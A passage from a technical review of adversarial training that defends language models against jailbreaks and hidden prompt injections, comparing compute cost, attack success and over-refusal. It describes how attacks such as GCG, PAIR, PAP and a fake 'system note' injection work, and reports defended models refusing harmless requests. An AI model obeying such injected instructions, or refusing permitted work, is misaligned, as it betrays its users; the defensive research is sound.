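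He and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they built both methods for text classifiers. Their figures are for one training example of 512 tokens.

| Model | R2D2, trillion FLOPs | CAT, trillion FLOPs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,750 | 184.5 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 331 | 75.9 | 4.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 162 | 32.2 | 5.0 |

Their estimate for CAT with k attack steps is (4k + 8)NT. Each attack step takes the usual 4NT. The weight update takes 8NT because it trains an adapter on both the original example and the attacked one, at 4NT each. For k = 8, N = 7.5 billion and T = 512, this gives:

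40 × (7.5 × 10^9) × 512 = 1.54 × 10^14 FLOPs

The run in the table used ten steps, for which the formula gives 48NT, or 184 trillion FLOPs.

The factor is 20 here and 299 in the earlier paper because of differences on the R2D2 side, not because of the switch from passes to FLOPs. At about 2NT per pass, CAPO's 24 passes per attacked example also come to 48NT. The R2D2 version used by He and colleagues attacks 200 examples in each round, adds the results to a pool and draws on the pool many times for training. It also tests 128 candidates per GCG step instead of 512. Per training example, this version needs the equivalent of 488 forward passes, compared with about 2,588 in the count by Xhonneux and colleagues, a factor of 5.3. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from the number of examples attacked, which a per-example count doesn't include.

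The ratio is higher for Llama than for the smaller models partly because of batch size. Llama trained on four examples at a time and the others on eight, so each round of attacks served 800 training examples instead of 1,600. That accounts for a factor of two, and the other settings that He and colleagues list don't explain the rest.

A factor of 5 or 20 is therefore a fair estimate of the saving over a version of R2D2 that reuses its attacks heavily, and the saving is a factor of 100 or more when every example gets a new GCG search. For budgeting, the absolute amount of compute is more useful than either ratio. If every example gets a ten-step attack, training takes 48NT. This is eight times the compute of ordinary full fine-tuning, or about 8 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 10 million tokens in the earlier example. The original CAT recipe attacks only one example in eight,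 which lowers the average to 9.5NT, or 2.4 times the compute needed to train an adapter on the same data without attacks.

Testing the model can then take more compute than training it. Mazeika and colleagues measured 20 minutes per GCG attack. At that rate, running GCG on 40 requests takes 13 GPU-hours, while the CAT training run takes less than one.

LAT takes about as much compute as CAT. Its backward passes are shorter, but this saves little when the attack is applied low in the network. At layer 4 of Llama's 32 layers, an attack step takes 3.7NT instead of 4NT. He and colleagues put the total for LAT on Llama at 167 trillion FLOPs, but most of its advantage over CAT comes from using eight steps instead of ten. With eight steps each, CAT would take slightly less compute according to the formulas, because LAT updates all the weights. On the GPU, however, CAT took 21% longer per update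 than LAT on the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 33% longer on the 3-billion-parameter one.

### Why embedding attacks might protect against text attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their model is far simpler than a chat model, so they can solve for the result of training exactly.

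Each prompt contains N worked examples, (x_1, y_1) to (x_N, y_N), and a new input whose y the model must predict. The rule is linear, y = w · x, with a new random w for every prompt. The model multiplies each x by an embedding matrix, W, and applies one layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. During training, the attacker may shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last M raw inputs by up to ρ to simulate a hostile suffix.

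A shift in a raw input passes through W and becomes a shift in its embedding, so training against the second kind of shift should help with the first. Fu and Wang prove a version of this as an upper limit on the model's expected error under the test-time attack:

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values of W, σ_i, measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O(…) means "up to a constant factor". A longer or stronger attack (a larger M or ρ) raises the limit, and a larger training radius ε lowers it.

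The proof assumes that the inputs and the rules follow Gaussian distributions, that the weights start from a special symmetric arrangement, and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the raw inputs. The training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to solve. Fu and Wang argue that the result also applies to chat models because these embed tokens by multiplying them by a matrix. That argument is an analogy, since a chat model has many nonlinear layers and its attacker tries to obtain a harmful answer instead of a wrong number.

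Another weakness of the bound is that a useless model can satisfy it. In the formula for the trained model, ε² appears inside a matrix inverse, so for any given W a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack and has a constant error, which the O(1) term allows for. The equivalent chat model would refuse every request. The theory also doesn't compare continuous attacks with other training data. In *SecPO* (2026), six continuous variants were slightly worse than training on a fixed set of text attacks at protecting Llama 3.1 8B against hostile instructions hidden in its input.

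The bound is lowest when the singular values of W are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT's loss. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of answer quality. On Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model rose from 37% to 65%, but GCG's success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%.

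These results give the theory only weak support. The version with the penalty also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and that change alone could explain the better answers from Vicuna. Making the penalty up to five times stronger produced no consistent trend in robustness or answer quality. Fu and Wang attribute this to how the optimiser rescales gradients.

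## Testing whether the cheaper attacks keep the benefit

Fu and Wang's theory does not establish whether models that resist embedding attacks also resist attacks made of real words. Experiments provide clearer evidence, but their results depend heavily on which attacks they include. Models trained with CAT stop some text attacks almost completely but usually fail against others.

### What a fair test needs

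A defence can work against one kind of attack but fail against another, so a test needs several kinds. GCG appends odd-looking tokens and AutoDAN adds a readable preamble, but both leave the harmful request unchanged. PAIR and a related method, TAP, rewrite the request. PAP rewords it with one of 40 persuasion strategies, for instance by presenting it as research. Human-written jailbreaks are prompts people devised to get around safety training.

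The attacks also need to be adaptive. Dékány and colleagues used PAIR to generate prompts against the ordinary Zephyr 7B model, and those prompts succeeded 15% of the time on a version trained with CAT. When PAIR attacked the CAT version directly, it succeeded 55% of the time.

An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the most useful measure is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds. If five attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all five succeeds on half the requests. The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Two of the adaptive attacks in *SecPO* may try up to 800 texts per example.

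The test must also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would resist every attack. Some of these requests should sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because a defended model is most likely to refuse those. The methods should be given similar amounts of training, since a longer run could otherwise explain the difference between them.

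Even a test that meets these conditions can be noisy. Dékány and colleagues attacked the same CAT model three times with the same five methods. At least one method succeeded on 70% of the requests in the first run, 40% in the second and 55% in the third. The success rate of PAIR alone ranged from 5% to 42.5%. Judging the answers adds errors. The standard check for one benchmark in *SecPO* searches the model's answer for a particular word. A manual review of 1,024 answers found 67 that contained the word although the attack had failed, often as part of a longer word.

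### CAT and MixAT against seven attacks

Dékány and colleagues retrained CAT from its public code and tested it on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They compared it with R2D2 and with their own method, MixAT, which runs the same ten-step continuous attack but often starts from a reworded request. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of a request x, the attack searches over

{ x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

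where x′ + δ stands for the embeddings of x′ after a shift of δ. About half of the training batches use PAP rewordings and the rest use the original requests. As a control, PAP-AT trains on the rewordings without shifting their embeddings. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr 7B, in percent.

| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | PAP-AT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85 | 7.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 0 |
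| Human-written jailbreaks | 100 | 45 | 0 | 57.5 | 5 |
| AutoDAN | 90 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| GCG | 85 | 0 | 12.5 | 55 | 12.5 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| TAP | 85 | 15 | 27.5 | 5 | 0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 55 | 15 | 0 |
| At least one of these | 100 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15 |

CAT kept most of the protection against GCG that R2D2 gets from its compute-intensive text search, and it did better than R2D2 against human-written jailbreaks. It was weak against attacks that reword the request, with PAP, TAP and PAIR each succeeding at least a quarter of the time. This is probably because CAT trains only on points very close to the original request, and a thorough rewording is much further away. PAP-AT did well against rewording but poorly against GCG and human-written jailbreaks. MixAT largely removed both weaknesses.

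The pattern held on five other models. The next table gives the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the share of harmless requests the model answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 designed to detect over-refusal.

| Model | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, CAT | Attacked, MixAT | Harmless, no defence | Harmless, CAT | Harmless, MixAT |
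|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 98.8% | 50% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 95% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 98% | 48.4% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 82.5% | 12.5% | 94.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42% | 47.2% |

The text of *MIXAT* gives 12.5% instead of 15% for MixAT on Zephyr, a difference of one request out of 40. The lower figure probably leaves out the human-written jailbreaks, since a repeat test without them also gives 12.5%. The sampling error is much larger. With 40 requests, a measured rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 30%, and 67.5% with about 51% to 81%. A larger test used 240 requests but left out GCG and the human-written jailbreaks. In that test, at least one attack succeeded on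 56% of the requests against a published CAT model and 7% against MixAT.

Unequal training lengths do not explain the difference. MixAT trained for 300 updates and CAT for 760. When Dékány and colleagues also limited CAT to 300 updates, at least one attack succeeded against it on 75% of requests.

The way the two kinds of attack are combined also matters. A variant called DualAT alternates between unshifted rewordings and continuous attacks on the original requests, so it trains on both kinds but never combines them. With DualAT, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15% and 25% with MixAT. On Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues also varied the share of batches with rewordings from 10% to 90%. This success rate stayed between 5% and 22.5% for MixAT but ranged from 15% to 72.5% for DualAT. Using rewordings in only 10% of batches was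 enough to lower MixAT's rate to 22.5%.

LAT was harder to assess because its results varied between versions. The published LAT version of Llama 3 8B failed on 40% of requests, but a version retrained from the public code failed on 67.5%. On Zephyr, one form of LAT gave almost no protection, with a failure rate of 97.5%. Another reduced the rate to 52.5% but also lowered the model's score on an easy science quiz from 81% to 32%.

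### What the extra protection costs to train

The training times in *MIXAT* cover models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The dollar figures assume about $1.50 per hour for an Nvidia A100 and $5 for the newer H200. The figures for PAP-AT and MixAT include the cost of having another language model write the rewordings, which is less than $1 per run.

| Model and method | GPUs | Time | Updates | Cost |
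|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | 2,000 | $192 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20 |
| Zephyr 7B, PAP-AT | 2 A100s | 2 h 50 min | 300 | $9 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 2 A100s | 4 h | 300 | $11 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 300 | $11 |
| Zephyr 7B, LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | $80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, CAT | 2 H200s | 11 h 20 min | 760 | $113 |
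| Qwen 2.5 32B, PAP-AT | 2 H200s | 3 h | 300 | $30 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, MixAT | 2 H200s | 5 h 15 min | 300 | $53 |

MixAT costs less than CAT only because it trains for fewer updates. Each MixAT update takes 17% longer on the 32-billion-parameter model and 52% longer on Zephyr. Even with the same number of updates, MixAT would cost at most a few tens of dollars more than CAT at these model sizes.

Here, a CAT update on Zephyr took about 32 seconds on two A100s, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues earlier reported 3.2 seconds on one, a 20-fold difference in GPU-seconds. The two measurements may cover different parts of the update, or the software may differ in efficiency. At the longer time, CAT takes 13 GPU-hours, a tenth of R2D2's 128, while the shorter time implies a reduction of about 185 times. The longer figure is safer for estimating compute because it comes from complete training runs.

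MixAT became even more robust when 10% of its training data used suffixes from 100-step GCG attacks. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr, from 25% to 15% on Llama 3 8B and from 15% to 5% on Qwen 2.5 14B. *MIXAT* describes the extra cost as five times in one place and eight times in another. Training took 7.7 to 8.1 times as long on the three models, which supports the higher figure. At $80 for a 7-billion-parameter model, this may still be worth paying for when security matters more than speed.

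GCG tests also took longer here than the 20 minutes per request assumed earlier. Dékány and colleagues estimate that 240 requests take six days on one A100, or 36 minutes each. At that rate, 40 requests take 24 GPU-hours, three times as many as the MixAT run took on the same type of GPU.

### Over-refusal

CAT and MixAT also make models refuse more harmless requests, a drawback the compute budget does not measure. The six models answered 94–99% of the harmless XSTest requests without a defense, 42–73% with CAT and 40–74% with MixAT. Adding rewordings in MixAT improved robustness but did not solve over-refusal, and four of the six models answered fewer harmless requests with MixAT than with CAT.

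Easier tests can miss this. The MixAT models answered 85–97.5% of the 40 simple questions that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote. Multiple-choice scores also barely changed. Qwen 2.5 14B's MMLU score fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%, while its score for chat answers on MT-Bench fell from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100.

Over-refusal also varies with the random seed. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, using different seeds. For each model, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests, but the models answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the XSTest requests. Since a run costs about $11 and XSTest needs only 250 short answers, a developer could train several copies and keep the one that refuses least.

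A developer can also adjust a low-rank adapter without further training, by multiplying its correction by a constant before adding it to the frozen weights. On Zephyr, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of ability, while constants above 1 made the model refuse much more often.

Over-refusal also affects current frontier models. *SecPO* reports that on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent must act on what it reads, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70% and GPT-5.5 completed 83%. The paper attributes much of Opus's lower score to refusals of harmless tasks. An undefended open model with 27 billion parameters completed 72%. The result shows that security measures can cancel out the advantage of a more capable model, but not which training method caused the refusals.

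### Text classifiers

Robustness is easier to measure in a classifier than in a chat model, because an attack succeeds whenever it turns a correct label into a wrong one. He et al. compared R2D2, CAT and LAT on IMDB film reviews. They also tested a version of LAT that trains far fewer weights and runs its attacks on a pruned copy of the model. The table shows how often GCG succeeded.

| Model | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Reduced-compute LAT |
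|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

On Llama, both continuous methods made the model far more robust than R2D2 did, with about a twentieth of the compute. On the two smaller models, CAT only matched R2D2's robustness, but used a fifth to a quarter of the compute. These results suggest that a continuous attack can replace GCG in training without reducing protection against GCG.

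The comparison probably makes R2D2 look worse than it is. The researchers chose the number of training rounds to fit their compute budget, using five for Llama, and they note that more might improve R2D2. They restricted LAT's attack to the last 20 tokens of each review, matching where GCG would later add its suffix. A developer who doesn't know where the attacker will add text would not have that advantage. The researchers also reported the best of several LAT settings.

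The test attack was also fairly weak. GCG ran for 10 rounds with 128 candidates in each, or 1,280 in total. Dékány and colleagues used 500 rounds of 512, or 200 times as many candidates. In these tests, He and colleagues did not try attacks designed around the details of each defence, or attacks that reword the text. They left out PAIR because it rewrites the whole input, so its results would be hard to compare with those of attacks that only add a suffix.

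The paper's results on two other datasets favour R2D2. On spam detection with Pythia, GCG succeeded 11% of the time against R2D2 and 29% against LAT. On PasswordMatch, a simple task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, GCG succeeded 4% of the time against R2D2 and 88% against LAT, compared with 92% against the undefended model. The paper's explanation is that a ten-token suffix is a large change to such a short input. If so, small continuous shifts are a good substitute for text attacks only when the attacker adds little text compared with the original input. The paper gives no results for CAT on these two datasets.

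### Hidden instructions

*SecPO*'s negative result concerns a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The continuous attack also differs from CAT's because it leaves the existing embeddings unchanged and adds ten new ones, which start as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". Five or ten gradient steps then change them to make the model more likely to obey the hidden instruction. The researchers tried both step counts with the new embeddings in three different positions, making six versions in all.

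The table compares them with training on fixed text attacks, using Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counts as successful if any of six standard ways of inserting the instruction works. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text attacks | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
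| Scattered through the instruction, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Scattered through the instruction, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of the instruction, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| End of the instruction, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the continuous versions improved on the fixed text attacks. Taking more steps made the models more robust at every position but also less capable. The most robust versions lost 8 to 21 points on MMLU-Pro.

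This is good evidence against adding free embeddings in this way, but weaker evidence against continuous training in general. *SecPO* tested only one model and one loss function, and CAT's small shifts to existing tokens might behave differently. The table also contains no adaptive attacks. The model trained on fixed text attacks failed only 1.8% of the time here, but 85–95% of the time against three adaptive attacks in the same paper. A difference between 1.8% and 2.2% on the easy test is therefore almost no evidence of which model would better resist a determined attacker.

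### Giving difficult examples more weight

Two refinements from 2026 change the loss in continuous training but not the attack. Fu and Wang's ER-CAT adds a penalty on the embedding matrix. As described earlier, GCG succeeded less often with this method on Llama 2 but more often on Vicuna. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples on which the attack works best.

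Ordinary training averages the loss over a batch, so one dangerous failure can disappear among many successes. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average that an opponent could produce by reweighting the examples within a limit. The limit is a distance r from equal weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For n examples with losses L_1 to L_n, the quantity to minimise is:

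min over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (λ + κ) × log[ (1/n) Σ exp(L_i / (λ + κ)) ]

Each example's weight is proportional to exp(L_i / (λ + κ)), where L_i is the example's loss, λ controls how uneven the weights are, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. If λ + κ is 10, the fourth gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 71%. The extra arithmetic is negligible because the model has already computed the losses.

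Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on CAT, CAPO and MixAT. One version of WARDEN solves for the best λ at every update, and the table shows its effect on CAT and CAPO. The success rates are averages over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last column covers the 40 simple harmless questions.

| Model and method | Average attack success | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
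| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5% → 6.3% | 90% → 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% → 0.1% | 85% → 97.5% |

The largest improvement without a serious loss of helpfulness was on Mistral with CAPO. Zephyr with CAPO became more robust but refused over half of the harmless questions. A second version, which learns λ gradually along with the model's weights, stopped every attack on Llama 3 when added to CAT but reduced the share of harmless questions answered from 100% to 65%. Added to MixAT, it reduced average attack success from 1.3% to 0% on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama 3, and both models answered slightly more harmless questions. The limit r also needs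 tuning. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest when r was about 0.1 and rose again at larger values.

These tests leave out PAP, TAP and PAIR, the attacks that work best against CAT, and they average over attacks instead of counting the requests on which at least one attack succeeds. CAT's 7.5% average on Zephyr is compatible with the 67.5% failure rate in *MIXAT*, because the average covers only the four attacks that CAT resists best. WARDEN takes little compute to try, but its benefit against attacks that reword requests is unknown.

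### Conditions for the benefit to carry over

Continuous training (CAT) works best when the attacker adds text around a request and leaves the request recognisable. Two attacks outside the main comparison in *MIXAT* fit this pattern. BEAST, a fast method of building suffixes, succeeded 87.5% of the time against ordinary Zephyr and never against the CAT version. An attack that puts examples of harmful answers before the request succeeded 94% of the time against Llama 3 8B and never against its CAT version. The same attack succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT, so adding rewordings to the training does not improve protection against every attack.

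If attackers can reword requests, the training data should include rewordings. The evidence is strong because the result holds on six models, but the protection varies. MixAT still failed on 52.5% of requests on Mistral 7B, where GCG alone succeeded 40% of the time. A developer can't assume that a result on Zephyr or Llama will hold for another model of the same size.

How the model runs after training also matters. Most of these experiments stored the weights in 4 bits during both training and testing. When Dékány and colleagues trained and tested Zephyr without this compression, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 67.5% to 90% for CAT and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT. Some of the rise for CAT may be noise, since its results varied considerably between repeated tests. They also sampled ten answers to each prompt from the MixAT version of Llama 3. Raising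 the temperature, which makes answers more random, hardly changed the average success rate but increased the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. A service that lets users regenerate answers therefore needs to be tested on several answers per prompt.

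## Reusing attacks and training fewer weights

Continuous attacks are one way to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. A developer can also search for text attacks more efficiently, reuse the attacks found, search against a smaller copy of the model, or train fewer weights.

### A large text search in parallel

The main run in *SecPO* trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. Continuous attacks had not helped with this problem, so the researchers searched for real text with a version of PAIR. One update runs as follows:

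1. Take a batch of 256 tasks and add an unrelated instruction to the data for each one.
2. Write eight versions of each instruction from templates, such as a false correction or an appeal to authority.
3. Run the current model on all 2,048 attacked inputs.
4. Have a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each response from 1 to 10 for how far it obeys the hidden instruction, and suggest improvements.
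5. Have an attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rewrite each instruction in the light of the scores and suggestions.
6. Test the rewritten versions in the same way until each task has had 30 rounds, then train on its highest-scoring attack, even if that attack failed.

In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers. The attack at the end of the data is a fake system note that requires a final "validation" step of making an anagram of "fire".

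With 19,157 tasks and 240 attempts at each, the model produced about 4.6 million trial responses. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, with eight of the GPUs used only for the search. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the run would cost $576, excluding the Gemini models, which handled about 4.4 million rewriting requests and 4.6 million scoring requests. Even at a hundredth of a cent per request, those would add $900, so a budget that counts only GPU-hours could miss most of the cost.

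The researchers decided against gradient-based text attacks partly because the fastest ones take about one GPU-minute per example. Attacking 19,157 examples would take 319 GPU-hours, plus the time to update the weights. Standard GCG, at 20 minutes per attack, would take about 6,400. But the total for the fastest attacks is only about a tenth more than the 288 GPU-hours of the actual run, so GPU time is a weak reason to prefer the PAIR search. A better reason is that gradient attacks tend to produce gibberish, which a simple filter can catch, whereas the PAIR search produces readable text, as a real attacker would.

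### Stronger attacks and a different loss

The earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on simple injected instructions that stayed the same throughout. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common loss for teaching a model to prefer one answer over another:

m = β log[f_θ(y | x′) / f_0(y | x′)] − β log[f_θ(ŷ | x′) / f_0(ŷ | x′)]

loss = −log σ(m)

Here x′ is the attacked input, y the answer to the user's task, ŷ the answer to the hidden instruction, f_θ the model being trained and f_0 a frozen copy of the original. The constant β sets the scale, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). The loss falls as the model makes y more likely and ŷ less likely, relative to the original.

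The original model follows the hidden instruction, so a model can improve a lot relative to it and still prefer the wrong answer. The new loss gives the frozen copy the clean input, x, instead of x′, so the comparison is with a model whose input doesn't contain the attack.

For any one example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but are scaled by different values of σ(−m). Suppose β is 0.1 and the attack raises the original model's log-odds of the wrong answer by 50. When m reaches 3 under DPO, the scaling factor has dropped to 5% of its maximum. The new loss subtracts 0.1 × 50 from m, which gives −2 and a scaling factor of 88%. It therefore continues to train the model on the examples where the attack most affected the original model.

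This change needs no extra compute. The clean inputs are fixed, so a developer can calculate the frozen model's probabilities before the search begins. CAPO saves compute in the same way.

The table separates the effect of the stronger attacks from the effect of the loss. It gives success rates for three adaptive attacks not used in training. The genetic search and TAP get up to 800 tries per example, while PISmith first trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning and then gets ten tries.

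| Model and training | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier defence | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new attacks, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new attacks, new loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, earlier defence | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reused attacks, DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reused attacks, new loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

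On Llama, most of the improvement came from training on the stronger attacks, which lowered the genetic search's success rate by 60 points. The new loss lowered it by another 17. On Qwen, which trained on attacks made for Llama, the stronger attacks lowered the rate by 33 points and the new loss by another 48. The table has no row for the new loss with the old, simple attacks, so it doesn't show how much the loss would achieve by itself. That result would be useful because, unlike the search, the loss adds no computation.

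Neither change made the models noticeably less useful. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, Llama's average score rose from 46.9% undefended to 47.5% defended, and Qwen's rose from 88.9% to 89.1%.

### Reusing the attacks on a larger model

The Llama run produced 19,157 optimised attacks. To protect Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers added the same attack texts to its training data, paired with Qwen's own answers. Training took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours, with no search for new attacks.

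A new search for attacks would have taken far more compute. Scaling the 56 GPU-hours down to an 8-billion-parameter model gives about 17, which suggests that the search took around 270 of the 288 GPU-hours in the Llama run. If search compute grows in proportion to model size, a new search for Qwen would take about 915 GPU-hours and the whole run about 970, roughly 17 times as many as the run that reused the attacks.

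The protection also extended to AI agents, although the training data contained only simple instruction-following tasks. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can make an agent misuse its tools, the genetic search succeeded 78.8% of the time against the earlier defence and 8.8% against the new one. With 80 cases, the true rate for the new defence could be from about 4% to 17%.

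Other training methods can also use the attacks, including SecOPD, a related method that trains the model on its own responses. When the researchers replaced the injected text in SecOPD's training data with the optimised attacks, the genetic search's success rate against Qwen fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. Nothing else in the training changed, so this is the clearest evidence that the reused attacks are useful in themselves.

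### Why fixed attacks did worse in MixAT

*MIXAT* reports weaker results with fixed attacks. Ordinary MixAT attacks the current model at every update, while the fixed version generates all the attacks on the original model and leaves them unchanged during training. With fixed attacks, at least one test attack succeeded on 25% of requests for Zephyr 7B, compared with 12.5% for ordinary MixAT, and on 52.5% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 25%. The paper's detailed results give 55% for Llama with fixed attacks, a difference of one request.

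The Zephyr result could be chance, since a rise from 12.5% to 25% is only five more requests out of 40. The Llama result is harder to attribute to chance. Harmful requests with no attack succeeded 12.5% of the time against the fixed version and never against the ordinary one. GCG's success rate rose from 22.5% to 40%, and PAIR's from 2.5% to 30%. The fixed version also answered more of the harmless XSTest requests, 56% compared with 40%, so part of the lost robustness may come from the model refusing less in general.

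These results are consistent with the ones from Qwen. *MIXAT* found that training on new attacks works better than training on fixed ones, while *SecPO* found that reused strong attacks work better than weak ones. Even with fixed attacks, MixAT was more robust than CAT, which generates new attacks but does not reword requests. Nobody has trained Qwen3.6-27B on newly searched attacks, so we don't know how much robustness it lost through reuse.

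The source of the attacks probably matters as well. MixAT's fixed attacks all targeted an undefended model, so nothing in them was developed to beat a defended one. The reused attacks in *SecPO* came from a search against a model that became more robust with every update. After about 30 of the 75 updates, the search rarely found an attack that worked, and the later attacks in the set are the strongest it could find against an already robust model.

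The two kinds of attack also differ in how well they transfer to other models. A continuous attack is a list of numbers fitted to one set of weights, and it may stop working as soon as those weights change. A misleading sentence can fool several models, but text doesn't always transfer well. Dékány and colleagues found that PAIR prompts written for the undefended Zephyr succeeded 20% of the time against the undefended Llama 3, while prompts written for Llama 3 itself succeeded 67.5% of the time. Plain requests to Llama 3 succeeded 25% of the time, so the prompts written for Zephyr gave no advantage.

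Reused attacks may work better for training a model to resist hidden instructions than harmful requests, because the problem is easier. In *SecPO*, a marker in the input separates the user's request from untrusted data, and the model only has to learn to ignore instructions in that data. A chat model has no such marker for harmful requests, so it must judge their content, however the attacker words them.

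Reusing attacks saves little when generating them takes little compute. MixAT passes over its data twice, so storing each continuous attack from the first pass for use in the second would at best halve the compute needed for the search, and a whole run on Zephyr costs only $11. The case for reuse is much stronger when the attacks from one compute-intensive search can help train several models.

### Searching on a pruned copy

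He and colleagues started with a version of LAT that updated all the weights of text classifiers. They kept generating new attacks but made both the search and the weight update smaller.

To shrink the update, they froze the model and trained a small correction to its activations, a technique called representation fine-tuning, or ReFT. At one chosen layer, it replaces a token's vector h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

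The matrix R picks out 64 directions in the vector. The correction replaces the values along those directions with new ones, Wh + b, calculated from the whole vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, R, W and b together hold about 524,000 numbers, or 0.0066% of the model's weights. The low-rank adapter in their version of CAT has more than 80 times as many.

The correction's effectiveness depends heavily on where it is applied. On Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. A classifier takes its answer from the last token, but the next attention layer also uses earlier tokens, so the attack can still affect the answer through them. Corrections near the end of the network also worked poorly, probably because the attack had already affected too many layers.

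The researchers prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the next attention layer's output when the correction covers all the attacked tokens. The proof assumes that the correction restores each vector to nearly its original value, so it shows why coverage matters but not whether training will find a correction that good.

They ran the search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks. To choose which neurons to remove, they scored each one on a small set of ordinary examples, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and dropped those with the lowest scores. A high score means that the neuron is active and that changing it would affect the answer. They then used each attack found on the copy to train the full model, which is also the one that runs after training.

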